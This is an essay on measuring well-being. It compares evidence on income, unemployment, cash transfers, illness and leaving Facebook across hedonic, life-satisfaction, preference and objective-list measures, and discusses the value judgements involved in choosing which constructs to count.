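Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also said whether they had experienced various emotions the day before. Kahneman and Deaton grouped the answers about emotions into three hedonic measures: positive affect (happiness, enjoyment, and smiling or laughter), "blue" affect (worry and sadness) and stress. They then estimated how each of 16 circumstances was related to the ladder rating and to each hedonic measure, holding the others constant.

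They published most of the estimates as multiples of the estimate for income. The table converts six of them back into the original units. The figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

| Circumstance | Positive affect (percentage points) | Worry and sadness (percentage points) | Stress (percentage points) | Ladder (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +3 | −6 | −3 | +0.64 |
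| College degree | 0 | 0 | +6 | +0.31 |
| Children at home | 0 | +2 | +7 | −0.07 |
| Chronic health condition | −4 | +7 | +9 | −0.31 |
| Headache yesterday | −13 | +20 | +29 | −0.50 |
| Spent yesterday alone | −21 | +13 | +11 | −0.48 |

"High income" means a household income of at least $4,000 a month, and households above that line had roughly four times the income of those below it.

Twelve of the 16 circumstances are associated with either better results on all four outcomes or worse results on all four. Higher income, health insurance, marriage, being over 60 and weekends are associated with better results. The results are worse for divorce, obesity, smoking, chronic illness, headaches, caring for a relative or friend, and spending the day alone. The four exceptions are having a degree, being religious, being a woman and having children at home. Women, for example, rate their lives slightly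 higher than men do and report slightly more positive affect, but they also report more worry, sadness and stress.

Agreement on 12 out of 16 is far more than the two we would expect from coin tosses, but the three hedonic measures overlap, and most people could guess the direction for headaches or divorce without a survey. The count also treats tiny estimates like large ones. Religion counts as a disagreement only because religious people report very slightly more worry and sadness. The measures agree on weekends only because the ladder estimate is barely above zero.

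The choice of hedonic measure also matters. Positive affect and the ladder have the same sign for 15 of the 16 circumstances, the exception being children. If stress replaces positive affect, the number falls to 14, and the exceptions are degrees and being a woman.

The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the measures rank circumstances similarly. The 12 circumstances on which all four outcomes agree form 66 pairs, and the test compares which circumstance in each pair has the stronger association with well-being, whether good or bad. Positive affect and the ladder match on 43 pairs, while two unrelated rankings would match on about 33. All four outcomes match on 32 pairs, just under half.

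Income and headaches are one of the pairs that come apart. On the ladder, having a high income makes more difference than having had a headache yesterday. On positive affect, the headache makes more than four times as much difference as the income. (Part of the gap comes from timing. As Kahneman and Deaton point out, the survey asked about yesterday's headaches and yesterday's emotions, while the ladder covers a person's life in general.)

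All of these figures are associations. Smokers may be unhappy because of smoking, or tense people may be more likely to smoke.

### Income

Kahneman and Deaton found a well-known disagreement between measures of well-being. Ladder ratings of life rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, and were still rising well above $120,000 a year. Positive affect, worry, sadness and stress stopped improving at about $75,000. People in the top income group rated their lives 0.23 points higher than people in the group just below, but the two groups' emotions were practically the same. On these figures, an increase in income from $100,000 to $150,000 would improve someone's life according to life-satisfaction theory but not according to hedonism.

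Better measurement removed most of this conflict. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. People answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across about 1.7 million answers, feelings improved with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

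The Gallup survey asked yes-or-no questions. Someone who goes from fairly cheerful to delighted says yes both times, so the survey records no change. Killingsworth notes that in the two studies that found a plateau, even the poorest group gave over 70% of their responses at the highest possible level of positive feeling. In his own data, only 5.5% of responses were at the top of the scale.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levels off with income only among the unhappiest 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rises by about 1.3 points out of 100 with each doubling of income up to $100,000 a year, and by about 0.2 points above that, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among the happiest people, the gains get larger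 above $100,000. They concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness, because the questions did not distinguish between degrees of happiness.

So the apparent conflict between the two constructs came mostly from a fault in one of the measures. This should make us cautious about other conflicts in the literature, many of which also rest on simple questions about emotion.

Income is still more strongly correlated with life satisfaction than with feelings. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation with the logarithm of income was 0.17 for life satisfaction and 0.09 for feelings, both of which are weak. Killingsworth and colleagues put the gap in typical happiness between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points out of 100. Someone who judges by life satisfaction will therefore think money matters about twice as much as someone who judges by feelings does, but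 neither will think it matters very much compared with other differences between people.

*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a newer study of 33 European countries over time, found that both life satisfaction and emotional well-being improved alongside economic growth. It suggests that some earlier studies found only weak links between income and emotions because their measures were limited.

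Some studies don't fit this pattern. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes several analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. A British survey found a negative one. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) used diaries in which people recorded everything they did on two days and rated their enjoyment of each activity from 1 to 7. After adjustment for employment, age, education and family circumstances, a doubling of household income was associated with about 0.2 points more life satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 10) and about 0.1 points less enjoyment.

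Longer working hours seem to explain little of the negative relationship. People with high incomes spend more of the day at work, which most people don't much enjoy, but the relationship hardly weakened when Hoang and Knabe adjusted for hours worked on the day of the diary. They suggest that richer people may also expect more from their days and so rate ordinary activities lower. The question may matter too, since enjoying what you are doing is not quite the same as feeling good while you do it. The samples also differ, because the British survey was nationally representative and Killingsworth's users were not. For now, it seems that income and good feelings usually go together in the best American data, but that the relationship is weak enough for a different question or country to reverse it.

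### Unemployment

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction in nearly every study. Its effect on daily feelings is much less clear.

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person reconstructed the previous day as a series of activities and rated how strongly they had felt four positive and four negative emotions during each one, from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the average negative rating from the average positive one to get "net affect", and then averaged it over the day, giving longer activities more weight:

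Net affect for the day = Σ (share of waking time spent on the activity) × (net affect during the activity)

Employed people rated their life satisfaction at 7.1 out of 10 and unemployed people at 4.6. Their net affect was nearly the same, at 4.23 and 4.24.

The match came from two differences that cancelled out. Unemployed people felt worse during most activities that both groups did. For instance, their net affect while watching television was 4.4, compared with 5.3 for employed people. But employed people averaged almost six hours a day at work, where their net affect was 2.7. Knabe and colleagues calculated what would happen if employed people kept their timetables but felt as unemployed people do in every activity outside work. Their net affect would fall by 0.45, and switching to an unemployed person's timetable would then raise it by 0.46.

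The British diaries give a similar result. Hoang and Knabe found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people but enjoyed their days slightly more. The gap in enjoyment appeared only on weekdays. The sample included only 123 unemployed people, and the gap in enjoyment disappeared when the researchers adjusted for income.

Krueger and Mueller (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, reached a different conclusion by following the same people over time. They surveyed unemployed workers in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks, during which 271 of the 4,465 people in the sample started a full-time job. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of lasting temperament. When people started work, their sadness and stress fell, and the share who were satisfied or very satisfied with life rose by 25 percentage points.

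| Study | Life satisfaction | Daily feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Knabe and colleagues, Germany | 7.1 employed, 4.6 unemployed (0 to 10) | Net affect 4.23 employed, 4.24 unemployed |
| Hoang and Knabe, Britain | 7.6 employed, 6.2 unemployed (0 to 10) | Enjoyment 5.29 employed, 5.47 unemployed (1 to 7) |
| Krueger and Mueller, New Jersey | 25 points more people satisfied after starting a job | Sadness 0.61 lower and stress 0.64 lower after starting a job (0 to 6) |

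Krueger and Mueller think the German study may have missed a difference because it didn't ask about sadness or pain. In a national American survey, they found that unemployed people were sadder and in more pain than employed people but less tired, and about equally happy and stressed. A researcher can therefore make unemployment look better or worse for people's feelings by choosing which emotions to include. (Pain is hard to interpret here, because poor health can cost people their jobs, and the New Jersey survey didn't ask about it.)

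The days covered don't explain the disagreement, because Krueger and Mueller used only weekdays, when employed people are usually at work, and that should have made unemployment look better. The stage of unemployment might explain some of the disagreement. People in the German sample had long been out of work and may have adjusted their days, while people in New Jersey were in their first weeks back at work and may have been relieved. Krueger and Mueller accept that relief could explain part of the improvement in stress and happiness, but doubt that it explains the fall in sadness, which showed no sign of reversing over the next 15 weeks.

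Hoang and Knabe later tried to replicate the American results. FORRT's *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records the outcome as mixed because the results depended heavily on whom they counted as unemployed and which measure of well-being they used.

*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (2024) followed jobseekers in Germany who were still employed but at high risk of losing their jobs, using monthly surveys and mood reports through the day. Life satisfaction fell among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, which are useful to study because one worker's temperament rarely causes them. The fall was smaller and not statistically significant among people who had registered as jobseekers for other reasons. Entering unemployment had no immediate effect on measures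 of mood or on "eudaimonic" measures, which cover things like a sense of meaning.

Averages like these can also hide opposite effects. In *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) found that unemployed people who saw good prospects of finding another job gained on several measures, such as satisfaction with their leisure, compared with being employed. Those who saw poor prospects suffered especially large losses of life satisfaction.

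People who dislike their situation can still have reasonably pleasant days. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe suggest that this is because some parts of life matter more when people evaluate their lives than they do from moment to moment. An unemployed woman watching a film may not be thinking about being out of work, but she will when asked about her life. Life evaluations and momentary feelings are different things, so asking better questions won't necessarily make the two measures agree.

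None of these studies measures preferences properly, but under the international definition of unemployment that Hoang and Knabe use, an unemployed person must have looked for work in the last four weeks and be able to start immediately. Most such people presumably want a job, although some may be looking only because their benefits require it. So preference theory and life satisfaction probably agree here. For the council, job placement should satisfy preferences and raise life satisfaction, while its effect on mood could be clearly positive, close to zero or slightly negative.

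### Cash transfers

Richer people differ from poorer people in many ways besides income, so cash transfers are a better test of whether money improves well-being, particularly when recipients are chosen at random. *Modeling the effects of physical activity, education, health, and subjective wealth* mentions programmes in Zambia and Kenya that raised recipients' happiness.

In 2022, Joel McGuire and colleagues published a review of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries that combined 45 studies with about 117,000 participants. After an average of two years, the transfers had raised subjective well-being by about 0.13 standard deviations and improved mental health by about 0.07. Both effects were small but positive. Cash also buys food, schooling and medical care, so we would expect gains on an objective list too. People seldom refuse the money, which suggests that it also helps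 satisfy their preferences.

In rich countries, the mental health gains from cash transfers may not last. In a large American trial, low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but that this improvement had faded by the second. The recipients still had more money to spend, so measures that agree soon after a programme starts can disagree later.

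### Parenthood and other life events

Parenthood is a difficult case for triangulation because many people want children and regard raising them as one of the best things in their lives. In the Gallup data, adults with children at home were about seven percentage points more likely to report stress than similar adults without them. They also reported slightly more worry and sadness and almost the same positive affect, and their ladder ratings were less than a tenth of a point lower. Parenthood would almost certainly score better on a preference measure for people who had chosen to have children.

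The Gallup figures compare parents with other people, so they can't show what happens when a particular person has a child. Maike Luhmann and colleagues addressed this in 2012 with a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time. It covered 188 publications and 65,911 people, and compared four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) with four work-related events (unemployment, re-employment, retirement and relocation). The events affected life satisfaction and feelings very differently, and for most events the effects on life satisfaction were stronger and more consistent between samples. How desirable people considered an event did not predict its effects well.

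That last result suggests that preferences disagree with the other measures. If people generally want to marry and have children, and dread divorce, a preference measure will largely reflect those wishes, while the other two measures apparently don't. But "desirable" here means desirable in general, and an unhappily married woman may want a divorce very much. To test preference theory, researchers would need to ask each person what she wants before such an event and follow her afterwards.

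### Illness

Ill health makes people worse off on both of Kahneman and Deaton's measures, life evaluation and emotional well-being. People with a chronic condition rate their lives lower on the ladder and report less positive affect and more worry, sadness and stress. Health is also on most objective lists of what is good for people, so the different accounts agree about it about as closely as they agree about anything in the evidence.

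The measures agree less about which illnesses to treat first. Health economists often measure preferences by asking members of the public to imagine a health problem and say how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. In *Valuing Health* (2012), Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared such preferences with people's reports of their own well-being. Anxiety and depression counted for more, relative to physical problems, in the reports than in the preferences.

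People who imagine being unable to walk far may think too much about the loss and too little about everything else that would fill their days, whereas depression affects how a person feels about almost everything. Someone who judges well-being by experience will conclude that the public misjudges illness when imagining it. A preference theorist can answer that people care about being able to walk for reasons other than how it feels, and that a patient who has adapted may still be willing to pay a great deal for a cure.

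A health service that relies on preferences will therefore tend to spend less on mental illness than one that relies on experience, although all of these conditions are bad for people by either measure.

### Choices and predicted happiness

In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones compared preferences with happiness directly in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They gave people pairs of imaginary options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater subjective well-being. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

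The two answers matched about 83% of the time. When they differed, other things people cared about helped explain the choice, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their families' happiness and their social status.

The 83% agreement is well above the 50% that guessing would produce, so people clearly choose largely what they think will make them happy. But Benjamin and colleagues asked the same people both questions, and some may have wanted to seem consistent. They also measured predicted happiness, and predictions can be wrong. If someone predicts correctly 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to whether she chooses what she expects to make her happier, she will choose what actually makes her happier only about 70% of the time (0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2). However, the researchers picked scenarios that involved a difficult trade-off. Everyday choices, such as whether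 to take a painkiller for a headache, are often easier and would probably show more agreement.

The reasons for the mismatches (purpose, control and family) are close to what objective-list theorists say is good for people, so these choices might agree better with an objective list than with happiness. But a choice made for the family's sake is poor evidence of what is good for the person choosing.

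### Leaving social media

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on Facebook that comes closer than most studies to covering all four constructs. Shortly before the 2018 American elections, the researchers asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who had asked for less than about $100 and paid them to deactivate.

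The people who left became slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. On a combined index of subjective well-being, they gained about 0.09 standard deviations. They also spent more time with friends and family. But they followed the news less closely, and their scores on a news knowledge test fell by about 0.19 standard deviations.

Hedonic and life-satisfaction measures favour leaving Facebook, while the preference measure favours staying, because users wanted payment to leave. Users who left spent more time with friends and family but became less knowledgeable, so the objective-list result depends on how much weight each gets. Under the unanimity rule, neither leaving nor staying counts as better.

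People's preferences may rest on false beliefs about an option they have never tried, as with the council's therapy programme. The experiment gives this some support, because after four weeks off Facebook, people asked for less money to stay off it for another four. But the drop was no more than about 14%, so most of them still valued using it highly. They may have cared more about keeping in touch with friends than about a small improvement in mood. Habit or fear of missing out could also explain why they still valued it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

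Allcott and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale before the 2020 election and reported the results in 2025. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by about 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by about 0.04, so the effect on feelings looks real but small.

### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest comparison of constructs is the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries, with annual follow-ups planned. It covers happiness, life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships and financial security. Researchers can therefore test the same predictors, such as age, marriage, employment and religious attendance, against many outcomes.

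Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues published the first results in 2025. Some of the clearest disagreements between measures appeared when countries were compared. Richer countries tended to do well on financial security and on people's evaluations of their lives, but many did worse than poorer countries on meaning. A government might therefore copy a different country depending on whether it judged its success by people's evaluations of their lives or by their sense of meaning.

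The study's breadth is valuable, but it doesn't fill the main gaps. It relies on self-reports, even for relationships and health, and doesn't measure how people would trade one good for another. The first results come from a single round of interviews, and the findings about childhood depend on what adults remember. Later rounds should show more about what causes these outcomes to change.

### Agreement by cause

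There seems to be no representative sample of questions for calculating how often measures agree in general. To build one, researchers would need to list the decisions that governments or individuals face, draw some at random, and test each option on all four constructs. Existing studies cover whatever interested their authors, and a surprising disagreement is easier to publish than an expected match. The figure of 12 out of 16 depends on which questions Gallup asked, and the 83% depends on which scenarios Benjamin and colleagues wrote.

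Sorting the evidence by cause is more informative than a single rate of agreement. "Untested" in the table means that these studies don't measure the construct directly, even where the answer seems easy to guess.

| Cause | Classification | What the measures show | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers in poorer countries | Same direction | Small gains in subjective well-being and mental health | Preference |
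| Chronic illness | Same direction, different size | Worse feelings and life evaluation; preferences give less weight to mental illness than experience does | None, if health itself counts as the objective good |
| A day spent alone | Same direction, different size | Much less positive affect, somewhat lower life evaluation | Preference, objective list |
| Higher income in rich countries | Same direction, different size in the best American data; opposite in British diaries | Life satisfaction rises; feelings usually rise less | Preference, objective list |
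| Unemployment | Ranges from same direction to opposite, depending on the emotions measured | Life satisfaction falls; feelings get worse, stay the same or improve slightly | Preference, objective list |
| Children at home | Opposite on some measures, with small differences | More stress, slightly lower life evaluation, almost no change in positive affect | Preference, objective list |
| A college degree | Opposite | Higher life evaluation, more stress | Preference; objective list, apart from the education itself |
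| Leaving Facebook | Opposite | Better feelings and life satisfaction, less news knowledge; users want payment to leave | None, though the objective list is only partly covered |

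## Whether choosing the constructs is a moral judgement

Leaving Facebook counts as an improvement if researchers look only at people's moods and life satisfaction, but not if they also ask what people prefer. The data are the same either way. The difference comes from somebody's decision about which constructs to include, and critics of triangulation can turn this into a general argument:

1. Whether the measures agree on a verdict depends on which constructs are in the set.
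2. No fact that is free of value judgements settles which constructs belong in the set.
3. So a verdict that rests on agreement between measures also rests on a value judgement.

This value judgement is at first prudential, meaning that it is about what is good for a person. It becomes moral when somebody uses it to decide how to treat other people. For example, a council that chooses constructs for thousands of residents may be acting on a view of the good life that many of them reject, whereas a woman who chooses constructs for her private diary imposes nothing on anyone.

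### Adding and removing constructs

The council's invented results show how much the set matters. With all four measures, job placement (A) and talking therapy (B) each beat doing nothing, and the other four pairs stay unranked. Removing one measure at a time has these effects:

| Measure removed | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | A and B beat doing nothing |
| Hedonic | A and B beat doing nothing; A beats C |
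| Life satisfaction | A and B beat doing nothing |
| Preference | A and B beat doing nothing; B beats A and C |
| Objective list | A, B and C beat doing nothing |

Councillors can change the result without disputing any of the data. One who wants to fund therapy only has to persuade her colleagues that preferences don't belong in the set of constructs, and one who likes the restaurant vouchers (C) can make them look beneficial by removing the objective list.

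But A and B beat doing nothing in every row. A unanimous verdict holds on each measure separately, so it still holds when some measures are removed. Only adding a measure can overturn it. Alexandrova points out that philosophers, especially outside the Western traditions, have also identified well-being with knowledge of God and with a meditative state. If the council added a measure of meditation, and a full-time job left people less time to meditate, A would no longer beat doing nothing.

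Supporters of any of the four theories can therefore accept the verdict on A. Only people whose theory the council left out have grounds to object.

Strictly speaking, some addition could overturn any verdict, because anyone can make up a theory that reverses it, such as the theory that only misery is good for people. The council would rightly ignore this theory because misery is plainly not good for people, but that is itself a judgement about well-being. The argument's conclusion is therefore hard to escape completely. It matters more whether the judgements that fix the set are ones that nearly everybody shares, like this one, or ones that people seriously dispute.

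### Which theories to admit

Taylor would admit every theory that is well established and widely held. To apply this test, the council would first have to decide whom to ask. If it chose philosophers, which theories they hold would be a factual question that a survey could answer.

Other groups would choose a different set of constructs. Monks, for example, might rank the meditative theory near the top if surveyed. In *Well-Being and Pluralism*, Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020) observe that life satisfaction is coming to dominate the social science of well-being, although most philosophers prefer other definitions. They also mention some evidence that ordinary people don't think of well-being as purely subjective.

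We defer to physicists about matter partly because their predictions come true. Philosophers of well-being have no similar record, so deferring to them means judging that their training makes them better than other people at telling what is good for us. That may be reasonable, but an AI that took its constructs from a list of mainstream theories would still be relying on the opinions of a small group. Such a list would also exclude new theories, however good they are. It would probably leave out Bishop's theory of positive causal networks, which he published as a book only in 2015.

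### How many theories there are

The council has four constructs because of how philosophers and social scientists happen to have divided the subject. In *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, Clark thinks Parfit's standard division into three families is poor. It leaves out Sumner's theory, on which well-being is satisfaction with one's life that doesn't rest on fundamental mistakes about it. It also combines views about tranquillity, the balance of pleasure over pain, and stable emotional condition under "hedonism". Clark calls the objective-list family an "everything else bin".

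Theories of well-being can be grouped in other ways. Hersch builds on a classification by the philosopher Christopher Woodard, who asks whether a theory counts only a person's experiences and whether it counts only things that she wants. The answers produce four groups, which differ from the council's four. One, for example, contains theories on which only wanted experiences count.

The number of theories matters a great deal if each gets a vote. By majority rule, A beats C by three votes to one, and the only vote for C comes from the hedonic measure. Suppose the council followed Clark and treated tranquillity, pleasure and emotional condition as separate constructs. If the vouchers did better than job placement on all three, the vote would be tied at three each, though the recipients' lives would be no different. Duplicates don't affect the unanimity rule.

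Life satisfaction and preference may be duplicates too. Parfit distinguished local desires, such as wanting a drink now, from global desires about one's life as a whole. He imagined someone addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, does no harm and is always available. Each morning the addict strongly wants the drug and gets it, so a theory that counts every desire implies that the addiction makes his life better. Counting only global desires avoids this, because hardly anyone wants to live as an addict. But on that version, a person's life goes well to the extent that it matches what she wants from it overall, and it is hard to see how this differs from her being satisfied with her life by her own standards.

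The possibility of false belief doesn't separate the two theories, though it has been suggested as a difference. Someone can be satisfied because she wrongly believes that she has what she wants, but both theories come in versions that require the belief to be true and versions that don't.

B beats A on life satisfaction, by 0.5 to 0.4, but loses on preference, by 0.2 to 0.5. If the two theories are really one, at least one of these measures is misleading here, because two accurate measures of the same property wouldn't rank A and B so differently. If the council trusts the life-satisfaction scores and drops the preference scores, B beats every other option. If it trusts the preference scores instead, A and B stay unranked. Under unanimity, adding an exact copy of a measure changes nothing, but a bad second measure of the same theory can still block a verdict. The council needs to find out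 which measure is at fault before it gives both a veto.

### From a theory to a score

Choosing a theory doesn't determine a score. Objective-list theorists still have to say what is on the list. Mitchell and Alexandrova cite the philosopher Guy Fletcher's list, which contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Health isn't on it, so on Fletcher's view health benefits people only by contributing to the other goods. The council's vouchers scored −0.1 on the objective list because of their effect on health. On Fletcher's list, evenings out with friends might give the vouchers a positive score, and they would then score higher than doing nothing on all four measures.

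The items also need weights. Suppose the council's list contains only health and friendship, and the vouchers lower health by 0.3 and raise friendship by 0.1. With equal weights the total is −0.1, as before. If health has a weight of w and friendship a weight of 1 − w, the total is

−0.3w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 − 0.4w

This is positive when w is below 0.25, so the vouchers beat doing nothing on every measure only if health counts for less than a quarter of the list.

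A statistical algorithm can supply the weights, but someone still has to decide that its method is a good guide to value. One common kind gives the most weight to items that rise and fall together. If friendship varied independently of everything else on a longer list, it would get little weight, no matter how much it contributes to a good life. The council could avoid weights by treating each item as a separate measure, but every extra measure makes unanimity harder to reach.

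Preference measures require a similar choice. Equivalent income compares people as if they all had good health, and using a reference value other than good health can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Clara and David have equally bad backs. Clara earns 2,000 euros a month and would give up 800 for a cure, while David earns 1,800 and would give up 300.

| Reference value | Clara | David | Worse off |
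|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 1,200 | 1,500 | Clara |
| Their present health | 2,000 | 1,800 | David |

Both rows are consistent with the same preferences. The reference value never changes how a person ranks her own options, which depends only on her preferences. But it does change comparisons between people and can change the average gain from a programme. Economists who use good health as the reference make an ethical judgement about when it is fair to compare people by income alone.

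Practical considerations influence researchers, but they don't settle these questions on their own, without a value judgement. According to Mitchell and Alexandrova, life satisfaction is popular largely because measuring it takes a single question that already appears in many big surveys. Economists have even used it to weigh the costs and benefits of ending the UK's Covid lockdown. But convenience is a good reason to use a measure only if it is informative about well-being. Tests of quality can't always settle these questions either. A question may belong in a questionnaire on theoretical grounds but correlate poorly with the other questions, and Mitchell and Alexandrova think researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to keep it.

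### Whose well-being counts

The council measures only the recipients' well-being. It could also have included their children, who may benefit when a parent's depression lifts, or the taxpayers who fund the programme. If it counted animals, it would have to consider what the restaurants serve. Choosing whose well-being to count is a moral judgement in the ordinary sense, and the council cannot settle it with a theory of what is good for an individual.

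Dogs and babies can feel pain, but they presumably can't judge their lives as a whole, so they have no life-satisfaction score. If a verdict requires agreement on all four measures, nothing can count as bad for a dog, even being burned. The council could drop life satisfaction for dogs and babies, but it would then need to explain why well-being includes life satisfaction for an adult human and not for a baby.

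### Trying to do without a theory

The council would avoid most of these choices if it could guide policy without any theory of well-being. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that existing attempts to do this all fail in at least one of three ways.

Some constructs cover only one part or cause of well-being. Wren-Lewis, for example, has argued that governments can promote psychological well-being because people need it to pursue whatever aims they have. This might justify paying for therapy without taking a view of the good life. But the council couldn't use psychological well-being alone to compare therapy with, say, better housing.

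Others give too little guidance. Hausman's account, for example, doesn't determine what to do when people's choices conflict with another trustworthy measure.

The remaining attempts rely on an unacknowledged theory. Hersch makes this criticism of Haybron and Tiberius, whose trust in people's own values needs some standard to support it.

Hersch examines only a few proposals, so he hasn't proved that every future one will fail. But there is a general reason to doubt that any will succeed, because treating something as evidence of well-being requires at least a rough idea of what well-being is. Triangulation doesn't hide its theories, since it uses four of them openly, but it often fails to guide a choice because it leaves the options unranked.

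Hersch's own proposal, "endorsed veridical experiences", also draws openly on theories of well-being. It takes experience from mental-state theories, endorsement from preference theories and reality from objective-list theories, and requires all three. He means each requirement to capture what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called the "hard core" of a research programme, the part its supporters won't give up even when they revise their other assumptions.

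Hersch had trouble characterizing objective-list theories. Saying that well-being consists in what is objectively good for a person would be circular, because it doesn't specify what that is. Saying that it consists in human excellence would leave out Sen, among others. Requiring that things actually happen was the only option he found that was neither circular nor too narrow.

Most objective-list theorists would probably not recognise this core. Their central claim is that some goods benefit people whatever their attitude to them, and Hersch's endorsement requirement denies that. He also leaves out welfare nihilism, the view that nothing is good for anyone, because including it would leave no well-being to promote. That is sensible, but it means he chooses the theories partly for the conclusions they let him reach.

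His account may even miss harms that all the usual theories recognise. Suppose a hospital mistakenly tells a woman she has cancer, and she spends a month in terror. Her experience is dreadful, she is dissatisfied with her life, she wants the fear to stop, and her health may suffer. But Hersch holds that false beliefs can't raise well-being. If they can't lower it either, much of her suffering won't count. He also suspects that the best measure of his construct will be an index with one part for each requirement, so the council would again have to choose weights.

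Hersch claims only to rely on theories "as agnostically as possible", not to have escaped value judgements. So the question for the council is how to make such judgements less partisan, rather than how to avoid them.

### Stating the value judgement as a condition

A researcher can keep a value judgement out of a finding by putting it in an "if" clause. In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel distinguished between appraising something by an ideal one endorses and estimating how far it has the features the ideal describes. A researcher who follows Nagel would write "if well-being is life satisfaction, unemployment lowers it" instead of "unemployment lowers well-being", and leave readers to decide whether well-being is life satisfaction.

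Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which conditions to test. Researchers can't adopt the community's definition of well-being, because people within a community disagree, and they can't test every definition, because there are too many. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but she thinks this would waste what scientists have learned about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

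Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, finds these objections weaker than they look. Researchers could report how many people in a community accept each definition. They could test a definition simply because nobody has tested it yet, without believing that it is correct. Philosophers or politicians who made these choices properly would listen to what psychologists had learned. He adds that we could treat defining well-being as a step before science, so the science itself might stay free of values. But he accepts that deciding where science begins is also partly a value judgement.

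Holroyd takes a position between the two in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*. He thinks scientists should state their findings conditionally because it prevents misuse. If an economist finds that people's savings vary with the class they say they belong to, a colleague who defines class by occupation might wrongly apply the result. But Holroyd agrees with Alexandrova that the choice of conditions depends on values. This seems the best view for the council's purposes. The council has to spend the money, and it can't act on a conditional finding without deciding whether the condition is true, so it makes little difference to the council where science begins.

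Triangulation makes that decision easier. The finding is that job placement improves well-being if well-being is pleasant experience, life satisfaction, getting what one prefers, or having the goods on a certain list. To act on this, the council only has to believe that one of these four theories is right. That is still a value judgement, but it is a weaker and therefore safer claim than any of the theories alone, and far more people can accept it. In the earlier example, the council gives a credence of 0.9 to the claim that one of the theories is true, but at most 0.25 to any particular theory.

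(The "or" covers only the versions that the council measured. Someone whose list has different items or weights hasn't agreed to the fourth condition just because she believes in objective goods.)

### Choosing the constructs in public

Alexandrova worries that scientists may fail to notice the value judgements in their measures, or may adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. In response, she proposes three rules: scientists should state their value assumptions, check whether a finding holds despite disagreement about them, and, if it doesn't, put the choice of measure to an inclusive public discussion.

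Triangulation means checking whether a finding holds across rival accounts of well-being. Alexandrova says it can provide objectivity "on the cheap". She hopes that good measures of child well-being already pass this check, because they track conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to other people. But she has in mind theories that contemporary Western communities take seriously. If people can dispute which theories to include, public discussion needs to come before the check as well as after it. Otherwise a finding could pass because nobody consulted the people whose views would have made it fail.

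The UK's Office for National Statistics has tried something like this. Between 2010 and 2012, it published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they gave a complete picture, whether each area had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office dealt with disagreement among experts largely by including as many items as practical.

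Including many items is a reasonable compromise for monitoring a country, but it would be a poor one for the unanimity rule, because each new item can block verdicts. A public body that wants usable verdicts has to exclude some constructs, and this will be the hardest part of the procedure to carry out fairly.

Alexandrova would like to go further than an online questionnaire, which people can choose to ignore. She proposes deliberative polls, in which scholars, researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of the people affected discuss the options and try to agree. She accepts that these would be expensive and might not work. Someone would also have to decide how to balance experts and the public, and what rule the group would use to reach a decision.

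Such a poll would give people a reason to trust the choice, because they could see how it was made and would have had a say in it. Alexandrova calls this procedural objectivity. It doesn't guarantee that the choice is correct. Her procedure requires the people affected to take part, so slave-owners could not have run it among themselves, but even a fully inclusive group can be wrong about what is good for people. The constructs would rest on the opinions of many people instead of those of a few researchers. One public decision about constructs is also easier to examine than thousands of separate moral judgements about individual cases, which is some improvement on systems like Delphi.

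### Revising the constructs against evidence

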